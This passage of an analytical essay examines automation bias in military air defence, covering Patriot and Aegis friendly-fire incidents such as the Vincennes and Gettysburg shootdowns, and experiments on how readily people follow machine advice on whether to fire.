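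In the same campaign, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles killed anyone or did any damage. Postol pointed out at the time that such short-range missiles are much easier to hit than Scuds, and no one can say how many people the nine would have killed. But the Air Force's ban seemed to do little harm because it came after the last missile. If the Air Force had imposed it on the first day, crews would have needed outside permission for each shot, often with too little time to get it.

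Hawley's remedy is to let trust vary with the situation. Crews should learn from experience when they can rely on the system and when they need to check it, which requires difficult exercises and commanders who tolerate doubt. In principle, a battery could use automatic mode during a mass missile attack and semi-automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are flying. Neither mode suits the harder case that the Defense Science Board expected in future wars, in which Patriot would have to deal with missiles and enemy aircraft at the same time.

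Friendly fire can still happen when a person decides whether to shoot. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Early suspicion fell on at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter, rather than a Patriot battery, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

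## Two Navy cruisers that fired on the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2024

The US Navy protects its ships with Aegis, which can do almost everything Patriot can. Navy policy has left less to the machine than Army policy did, but Navy crews have made equally serious mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. Its officers had acted on spoken reports that contradicted the ship's accurate data. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The sailors on watch thought their faulty equipment was working.

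### Adjustable rules

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. The radar follows many aircraft and missiles at once, and the computers combine these tracks with IFF replies and with data from other ships and aircraft. The crew can automate parts of the work by switching on rules, which the Navy calls doctrines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, compares these functions with Patriot's.

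| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | By hand, or with separate rules that send IFF queries, label tracks and remove false ones | By hand, or in automatic identification mode |
| Picking out threats for a person to engage | "Auto SM" rule | Semi-automatic mode |
| Firing unless a person intervenes | "Auto-Special" rule | Automatic mode |

The crew can use the identification rules separately or together, and can limit automatic IFF queries to a chosen area. A captain could therefore let the computer query every aircraft near the coast but leave sailors to decide which ones are hostile. Hawley found that Patriot lacked this kind of flexibility. The two systems differ only in degree, though, and Kahn and colleagues consider them very similar. Both fire automatically only at threats that meet set conditions, and both let a person stop an automatic engagement. More settings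 also give a crew more to keep track of, and in 2003 a Patriot director made a serious mistake by losing track of just one.

### Army and Navy policy

According to Kahn and colleagues, the larger difference is how the two services told people to use the machines. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when automatic rules are running. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army was biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human, and present the *Vincennes* as an example of the harm the Navy's bias can do.

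The 1991 manual is imperfect evidence for this conclusion. The Navy issued it three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so it cannot show how that crew had learned to regard their equipment. Its advice is also less cautious than it first appears. If a contact did not give a correct IFF reply, sailors were to have as many air units as possible check it, but if time was short they were to assume it was an enemy. A missing reply is weak evidence when the equipment may be broken, yet crews with no time to check were to treat it as decisive, so a crew could distrust its equipment and still be quick to fire.

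### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* was one of the first ships to use Aegis in battle. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck another US warship, the *Stark*, and revised rules of engagement reminded captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used. US forces in the Gulf had orders to label all tracks that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

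On the morning of 3 July, the *Vincennes* and the frigate *Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the cruiser's guns had jammed, and the ship heeled sharply in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes after the last scheduled departure time. It flew towards the two ships inside a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide, three or four miles from the centre line.

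The airliner's transponder was sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use, rather than Mode II, a military code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his team compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The table below draws on the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), including the reviews by two senior officers who approved it. Times are in UTC.

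| Time | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| About 06:47 | The ship first detects the aircraft, which is sending Mode III | "Unidentified assumed hostile" |
| Next few minutes | The main radar system registers only Mode III; a separate console picks up one Mode II reply | An F-14; one officer suggests a commercial aircraft |
| About 06:50 | Steady climb | The captain learns of an approaching F-14 that is ignoring warnings |
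| 06:53:45 | Still climbing, about 15 nautical miles away | Altitude reports to the captain are correct up to this point |
| Next 20 seconds | Still climbing | A sailor reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Above 13,000 feet, nine or ten nautical miles away | The captain, Will Rogers, gives the order to fire |

Rogers had known about the aircraft for about four minutes, but for most of that time he was concentrating on the gunboats. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait, partly because the aircraft was not sending out the radar signals he expected from a fighter. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command and one of the reviewing officers, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

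The F-14 label probably came from a real signal that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft. An operator had pointed a separate IFF console at the area around Bandar Abbas. When he selected the airliner's track, the console did not automatically follow it, so he could have been reading a reply from somewhere else. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, and the reviewers thought a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas might have sent the Mode II code, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Snopes reports that no console showed Mode II, but Crist and the other reviewer, Admiral William Crowe, accepted that the separate console had registered it once.

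The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a small display at an individual console. The sailor who called out that the aircraft was descending had one of these displays, which would have shown a steady climb. The officer advising Rogers on air threats also had one in front of him, but he passed on the report without looking at his display. He later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." He had worked with these sailors before and found them reliable.

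Rogers, in turn, trusted this officer, whom he considered his best at air defence, and did not usually read the consoles himself. He had moved the officer to the seat beside him for operations in the Gulf. That left someone qualified only through on-the-job training to coordinate the air-defence team, and Crist thought the change had removed a double check.

Aegis had the aircraft's altitude right but did not identify the aircraft. Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify a type of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what Aegis did when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian one that was climbing. The crew trusted one another, and nobody compared the spoken reports with the consoles. Since Aegis had not identified the aircraft, they did not overrule a correct identification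 out of distrust for the machine.

The crew's errors also reached the public when Crowe first announced that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 mph, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it had been climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor, at no more than 475 mph. Crowe's later review puts it at more than 13,000 feet when the cruiser fired, so the 10,000-foot and 13,000-foot figures may refer to different times.

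### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who has settled on one account of events misperceives new information to fit it. In their words, "the mind may reject incongruent data". Someone who was sure an F-14 was attacking would expect it to dive, and might then believe it was diving.

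Crist found this persuasive. The sailor who reported the descent was certain the aircraft was an F-14, though nothing on his display supported what he said. He was also highly agitated. He repeated his warnings in every gap on the voice circuit because he feared the gunboats would distract the officers, and towards the end he was reportedly yelling. Three others on watch backed his belief that the aircraft was descending.

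That support may be weak, because Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the three reached their conclusion independently. Four people listening to the same circuit could all repeat one person's mistake. The medical team also arrived after the hearings closed, which made it hard to separate what people misperceived at the time from what they misremembered later. Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling, and said the inquiry had not satisfactorily reconciled it with the data.

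Other explanations depend less on the crew's state of mind. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and the old number later went to a US Navy aircraft descending elsewhere in the region. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. A 1992 thesis, listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*, examined organisational factors instead of stress, which it described as the focus of research on the *Vincennes*. These accounts can be combined with scenario fulfilment. The reused track number might explain how a false altitude entered the conversation, and the crew's shared belief that an F-14 was attacking might explain why nobody questioned it.

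Crist also recommended research on how stress affects the crews of complex warships. In 1990 the Navy began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers found that experienced Aegis officers seldom compare options. They usually recognise a familiar pattern and respond accordingly. If the evidence is confusing, they try to build a story that explains it. Scenario fulfilment therefore looks like a side effect of ordinary expertise, because the habit that lets an officer act in seconds can also make a wrong first impression hard to correct.

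TADMUS researchers developed two kinds of remedy. To address the crew's silence about the false altitude report, they developed team training in which sailors practised offering information before anyone asked for it and reviewed their own mistakes after each exercise. They also developed a display that made the true altitude easier to find and set out the evidence for and against a track being hostile, so that an officer would see the facts that did not fit. Both improved performance in simulations, but crews in a simulation know that no one will die, so these results are limited evidence of how a crew would behave in the *Vincennes*'s position.

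### Whether the right altitude would have mattered

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude error contributed to the shootdown. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also doubted that the mistaken F-14 label was decisive. Without it, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". Rogers would have had to treat it the same way, because it had taken off from an airfield that the military used, was heading straight for his ship, and was not answering.

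If Crowe was right, a crew that read every display correctly might still have shot down the airliner. The main cause would then be the directive to label every track from Iran as a presumed enemy. Fighters and airliners leaving a shared airport got the same label, so it didn't help the crew tell them apart, yet it left the pilot to prove that his aircraft wasn't hostile. Crist ordered a correction to the directive.

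The crew also treated the airline pilot's silence as stronger evidence of hostility than it was. Snopes reports that the ship sent four warnings on a military emergency frequency and three on a civilian one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies where an airliner was most likely to respond. Crowe faulted the airliner for not monitoring the civilian emergency frequency, but the silence was still consistent with an innocent pilot talking to air traffic control.

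Neither reviewer blamed Rogers. The Secretary of Defense approved the inquiry's findings. According to the archive copy of the Department of Defense report, he also withdrew an administrative censure that Crist had reported. Crowe found that Aegis had "performed as designed", asked for displays that would make vital information easier to find, and strongly endorsed keeping an Aegis cruiser in the region.

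The Navy's leaders therefore kept their confidence in Aegis, whereas the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire after only three deaths. One likely reason is that the tapes showed the ship's sensors had worked properly, while investigators found serious faults in Patriot. Who was killed may also have mattered. Patriot had killed allied airmen, and the Air Force had to keep sending its own pilots within range of it, whereas the *Vincennes* had killed foreign civilians, who had no say in whether the Navy kept relying on Aegis.

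### What had failed aboard the *Gettysburg*

By 2024, Aegis had had more than three decades of upgrades. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* pointed out that the *Gettysburg* had far better sensors than the *Vincennes* and could draw on data from other ships and aircraft. It was therefore puzzling that the cruiser had shot down a Navy jet on a predictable refuelling flight.

The Navy's 152-page investigation, released in redacted form in December 2025, found that the systems meant to identify friendly aircraft had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly dropped out. It failed again that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The IFF system had several intermittent faults. Investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How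 USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* described out-of-date IFF data on the screens and missing replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted military code. An E-2D radar plane could have provided another view, but it was having trouble with its radar.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of three Aegis cruisers, had given a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay published months before the investigation. He wrote that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before each shot and will not fire at an aircraft that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. But one of the ship's programs had three faults that sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports from friendly aircraft, and reports from sailors who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. He added that another system that might have identified the jet independently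 was not working, and that the ship had not reported this.

Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so his account needs some caution, but the official findings support important parts of it. The investigators listed faults in IFF and in the Link 16 position messages. A Navy officer later told reporters that the problem connecting IFF with other systems existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. If Eyer is also right about the software, three apparently separate safeguards all depended on one faulty program. An officer who found no IFF reply, no Link 16 position and no report from the radar-emissions operator might think that three independent sources agreed, when the same program had held up all three messages.

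An IFF failure is especially dangerous because it makes a friend look like an enemy. Suppose a track is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and enemies never reply. If a working system misses one friendly reply in nine, a missing reply raises the probability that the track is hostile to 90%. If a fault makes the system miss half of all friendly replies, a missing reply raises it to only 67%. If no replies are getting through, a missing reply is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50%. A sailor who does not know about the fault will still think the track is 90% likely to be hostile.

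### Training and planning

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its group, but the cruiser and the carrier were apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea on the deployment. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had been back in the Red Sea for just three or four days. An official in the group told investigators that he would have liked a joint exercise of more than two days, because the crews never had time to find out what did not work and try something else.

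Eyer claims that the *Gettysburg*'s performance in training before the deployment would once have counted as a failure, and that the Navy certified the ship because it had too few cruisers. The investigation also criticised the watch team's proficiency. According to Business Insider, investigators thought fatigue might have contributed.

The planning for that night was also poor. The *Gettysburg* had not helped plan the evening's air strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The carrier's aviators had prepared an air-defence briefing, but it was not fully approved and did not reach every unit involved. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with his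 concerns.

### Five minutes in the Red Sea

As the jets came back, a new team took over in the *Gettysburg*'s combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming sailors did not know about the IFF malfunction. Some of those on watch also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. At about the same time, the cruiser was recovering a helicopter and had to reduce its radar coverage, which it restored only shortly before it fired.

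According to Eyer, at least one operator had received a valid IFF reply from the F/A-18 before this reduction. When the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming anti-ship missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer writes that a woman aboard the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

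Between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC, in the early hours of 22 December local time, the *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s. The crew of the first jet saw the launch and assumed the missile was heading for a drone. Then it turned towards them. "Are you seeing this?" the pilot asked his weapons officer. Both men ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them.

The second jet was approaching the carrier when its crew saw the explosion and another missile coming. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

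Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." At 23:25, a military lawyer with the strike group noticed that a contact the ships had been treating as a cruise missile now had the blue symbol of a friendly aircraft. The battle watch captain, who represented the group's admiral and could have stopped the engagement, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. By then the shooting had been over for some time. The admiral's staff could override the cruiser at any moment, but it fired two missiles in about a minute, which left them little chance to realize they needed to.

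### What the crew believed

The investigators blamed distractions and an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. They also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). These findings suggest that the sailors believed what their screens showed.

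But several crew members knew that IFF often failed, and told investigators so. The sailors on watch that night did not know it was failing then. If the outgoing team had told them, the missing replies would have looked more like a fault and less like a threat. Sailors can't use an earlier shift's experience to judge how far to trust a machine if that shift doesn't pass it on. The *Gettysburg* crew had also failed to report its equipment problems properly to higher command, and Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had not assessed the total risk.

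The shootdown complicates the contrast between the services that Kahn and colleagues published in November 2024. A month later, a Navy crew made the kind of error they had associated with the Army. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Aegis fired without a human order. A captain decided to shoot, as intended under Navy policy, but he and his team relied on displays they had not checked. Putting people in charge of identification does not protect against automation bias if all their information comes through the same faulty computer.

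Sailors' willingness to contradict the captain was supposed to be the other safeguard. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes of the 2024 incident. The *Vincennes* had the same weakness in 1988, even though its data were accurate. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the team kept identifying it as an F-14.

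### How the Navy judged the two captains

The *Gettysburg* inquiry concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. It still accepted that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited him, and that his team had failed to help him regain a clear picture of the situation.

Crowe had judged Rogers by a more lenient standard in 1988, based on whether the decision was reasonable "given what was in his mind at the time". If the Navy had considered what information was available aboard the *Vincennes*, it would have judged Rogers much more harshly, because the correct altitude was on a console a few feet away. The *Gettysburg* standard gives a captain more reason to make sure that his crew checks its equipment, but the *Vincennes* standard is fairer to someone who had less than a minute. Under either standard,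 a captain still has to find the one correct reading among dozens while missiles may be on their way.

Eyer warned that the Navy tends to blame one captain to avoid harder questions about everyone else. Hodges left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times noted that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the released report does not specify whether his departure was a punishment.

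Besides replacing the captain, the Navy had by December 2025 spent over $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. Before the report came out, accounts by aircrew whom the *Gettysburg* had put at risk appeared on social media. Investigators attributed the leak to anger that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone accountable. This shows that some aviators lost confidence in their leaders, but not whether they lost confidence in Aegis, which still protected the carrier they had to land on.

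An equipment malfunction can occasionally prevent a mistaken shootdown. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at a US Reaper drone by mistake. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned.

### Friendly fire in the Iran war of 2026

Two further incidents in 2026 show how little the public may learn about the causes of a shootdown. The first was Kuwait's downing of three US F-15Es on 2 March. Although some early reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported three days later that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. Neither government had explained what happened. The article did not establish whether the IFF transponders on all three jets had failed or the Kuwaitis had failed to recognise their replies.

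Despite the magazine's headline, these reports do not show that AI or other automation played a role. If a Patriot battery fired, investigators would need to know which mode it was in and what its crew saw. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the explanation might have more to do with what he saw and what controllers told him. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports that one of the American pilots was flying again within about a month, when an Iranian surface-to-air missile hit his jet. His return to combat does not show that he trusted Kuwait's air defences, since pilots fly where their commanders send them.

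On 4 December, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran launched drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". A US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It was still unclear whether a weapon had hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

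The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting." Central Command was still investigating and had made only a preliminary finding. It had not said how the other aircraft's crew mistook the F-16 for an enemy, or whether an automated system had advised them, so no role for automation has been established in this loss either.

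## Experiments on following a machine's advice to shoot

Experimenters can give hundreds of people the same target and the same advice, change one detail, and count how many follow the machine, whereas investigators of a shootdown have to infer what a crew believed from tapes and testimony. The experimental results appear to conflict. In some experiments, people reject a good machine after seeing it make mistakes. This is an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to discard a machine's advice despite evidence in its favour. In others, people abandon their own correct answers because a machine's random advice contradicts them. Whether participants could see the machine's errors explains much of the apparent conflict.

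### A camouflaged soldier at Fort Sill

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

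Explaining why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, including when their trust was unwarranted.

The students saw more than one error, so the studies do not show that a single mistake is enough to destroy trust, but a simple calculation shows how it could be. Suppose a soldier thinks there is a 95% chance that a new aid is good, meaning it is wrong 1% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is poor, meaning it is wrong 20% of the time. The odds that it is good are 19 to 1. A poor aid is 20 times as likely to make an error, so seeing one error cuts the odds to 19 to 20, and his confidence in the aid falls from 95% to 49%.

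Trust takes much longer to recover. A good aid is right 99% of the time and a poor one 80%, so each correct answer multiplies the odds that the aid is good by only about 1.24. The soldier needs about 14 correct answers in a row to be 95% sure of the aid again. If he switches it off after the error, he won't see the correct answers that would restore his trust.

In the same calculation, an explanation can keep an error from lowering the soldier's trust. If he learns that a certain kind of shadow fools good and poor aids equally often, an error caused by such a shadow does not help him tell which kind he has, so he remains 95% sure that his aid is good. If the explanation is wrong, he still stays at 95%, when the error should have lowered his confidence.

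In this model the order of errors and successes doesn't affect the soldier's final belief, but it may matter a great deal to real people. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a thesis at Georgia Tech, complained that earlier research had concentrated on how often machines err and almost completely ignored when. An aid that fails on a soldier's first patrol may do more lasting damage to his trust than one that fails on his fiftieth, even if both have the same overall record.

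### An aid on the rifle

In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a device that could attach to a soldier's rifle. It works like an aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, except that a laser on the gun queries a transponder on the other person's helmet. If no reply comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009) summarises the Canadian defence research project that included their experiment.

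To recognise over-reliance, the researchers first had to work out how much reliance would be right. They used signal detection theory, which describes a shooter by his sensitivity (how well he tells enemies from friends) and his response bias (how readily he fires when unsure). Researchers calculate both from the share of enemies and the share of friends that he shoots.

The best response bias follows from the firing rule described earlier, under which a soldier should fire only if the odds that a target is hostile exceed F/M, the harm of shooting a friend divided by the harm of sparing an enemy. Suppose he considers the two mistakes equally bad, and silence from the transponder makes the odds 4 to 1 that the target is an enemy. He should then fire unless what he sees favours a friend by more than 4 to 1. If broken transponders are common and silence makes the odds only 2 to 1, he should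 hold fire when what he sees favours a friend by more than 2 to 1. If he still requires more than 4 to 1 before holding fire, he is over-relying on the aid.

Participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability. Those who thought it reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but believing it reliable did not correlate strongly with relying on it. Bryant infers that trust links belief to action. When the researchers told participants the aid's true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

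This result is encouraging, but it requires somebody to know the machine's true reliability. In an experiment, the programmer sets it. The sailors on watch aboard the *Gettysburg* believed that their IFF was working, and a reliability figure from a test range would only have made them more certain.

The team's second experiment varied how the aid was activated and what form its feedback took. These changes affected how much people trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. An army that measured trust with questionnaires might therefore detect changes that didn't affect how soldiers shot. A third experiment compared ways of displaying reliability. Participants told enemies from friends better when a symbol faded as the aid became less reliable, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its identification of the target.

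Making an automated aid more transparent may help people more than giving them feedback on their trust in it. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback on how well participants had calibrated their trust did not make them use an aid more accurately, and it did not add to the benefits of transparency.

### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to worthless advice from a robot. Each participant directed a simulated drone over 12 sites. At each site, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared one at a time for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant recalled whether it had shown enemies or allies and rated their confidence from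 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. To make the task feel serious, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the devastation left by a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect the innocent simply by refusing to fire.

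| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's disagreement contained no information, so the best strategy was to ignore it. A student who was right 72% of the time was still right about 72% of the time when the robot disagreed, and the robot was right the other 28% of the time.

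Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the robot's frequent disagreement that it was faulty. But participants had only 12 trials and were not told who was right, so this would have been hard to infer. A robot with 90% accuracy would have agreed with a typical student in about eight of the 12 trials (68%), and the guessing robot agreed in six. Few people would notice that difference and be sure it meant the robot was faulty.

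The participants' main mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated its ability at 3.78 and their own at 2.85. People are usually right to defer to a partner they believe is better at a difficult task. In the laboratory, the robot had also agreed with every participant in the practice trial, which may have raised their opinion of it.

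Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. The researchers take this as evidence that people trusted the robot's competence rather than simply conforming. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so someone who had repeatedly deferred to the robot might have called it intelligent partly to justify deferring.

When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident in it, even though the robot was just as likely to agree with a wrong answer. An operator who treats such a machine as a second opinion could fire with more confidence without having better evidence.

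The robot's appearance made little difference. Students responded in much the same way to a life-sized robot and to a projection of it. Online, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot, 68.9% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1% with one that displayed its verdicts as text. The talking versions used scripted lines, such as "Thank you for changing your mind." A language model could argue against a user's particular objections, but this experiment did not measure how much harder such an adviser would be to resist.

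Participants were less willing to change their answer when they had first identified the people below as allies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be more easily swayed by unreliable advice not to kill than by unreliable advice to kill. That would give some protection to civilians, but not to a crew facing an incoming enemy missile.

To reduce overtrust, the researchers propose making people think for a while before they receive the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. The first proposal may not help much by itself. Participants in both experiments had already given an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot gave its advice, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed.

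### Nine thousand people identify an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. Their experiment involved about 9,000 adults, split roughly evenly among Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely obscured. After most answers, they received advice from what the researchers described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then change their answers. The researchers also described the adviser either as having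 "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. This figure is not directly comparable with those from Holbrook and colleagues because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed and respondents had no reason to switch. If the adviser disagreed about half the time, and almost nobody switched when it agreed, respondents switched in roughly 46% of disagreements. This is still less deference than Holbrook and colleagues found, but it is much closer to their figures than 23% is.

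Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They thought novices would be wary, people with a little knowledge would be overconfident, and experts would know when to doubt it. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of people changing their minds on an algorithm's advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top. The swing was larger for familiarity alone, measured by whether people had heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere. The chance rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

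The curve has the predicted shape, but it is less clear what it means. The experts switched even less often than the novices, whom Horowitz and Kahn describe as averse to algorithms. A low rate of switching could reflect good judgement or stubbornness, so the rate alone cannot show that experts were better calibrated. Better evidence comes from respondents who had done badly in the practice rounds. About half of the switches made by the least knowledgeable of them replaced a wrong answer with a right one, compared with nearly 70% among the most knowledgeable.

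The experiment probably contained few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on both knowledge questions. The effects were modest, and the variables in the main analysis together explained about 2% of the variation in switching. An army could not use a quiz about AI to predict which of its operators would follow a bad recommendation.

Describing an adviser as thoroughly tested increased switching by less than two percentage points. When the adviser was an algorithm, the description hardly affected people with little general trust in AI, but those with more trust switched noticeably more often. If soldiers react the same way, publishing an autonomous weapon's test results will mostly reassure those who already trust AI.

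### Why people reject one machine and obey another

The students at Fort Sill and the participants in the drone task both assumed at first that the machine was good at its job. The students then saw it fail, but the drone participants were never told who had been right, so their high expectations lasted through all 12 trials. This would mean that visible errors cause the swing from overtrust to undertrust that Mayer described. Patriot crews before 2003 were in a similar position to the drone participants, because the Army had told them to trust a system whose misidentifications they rarely saw for themselves.

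This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly because they also differ in their tasks, participants and machines. A direct test would run the drone task twice, once with feedback after each trial and once without. If seeing the robot's errors is what makes people stop following it, the group with feedback should stop within a few trials.

Even then, some people might keep following the machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite work by Chong and colleagues in which people often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes, and so fell into a cycle of relying on a poor system. An error damages trust in a machine only if the user attributes it to the machine. In a combat team, the same misattribution could last for years, because an inquiry might blame a sergeant for a misreading and never examine the software.

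People who are less confident in their own judgment are also more likely to defer to the machine. In the student experiment, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been 66% confident in it on average, and those who changed it had been 49% confident. Horowitz and Kahn found that respondents who got every practice round wrong later changed their answer after more than 25% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Respondents had little reason to be confident, since on average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

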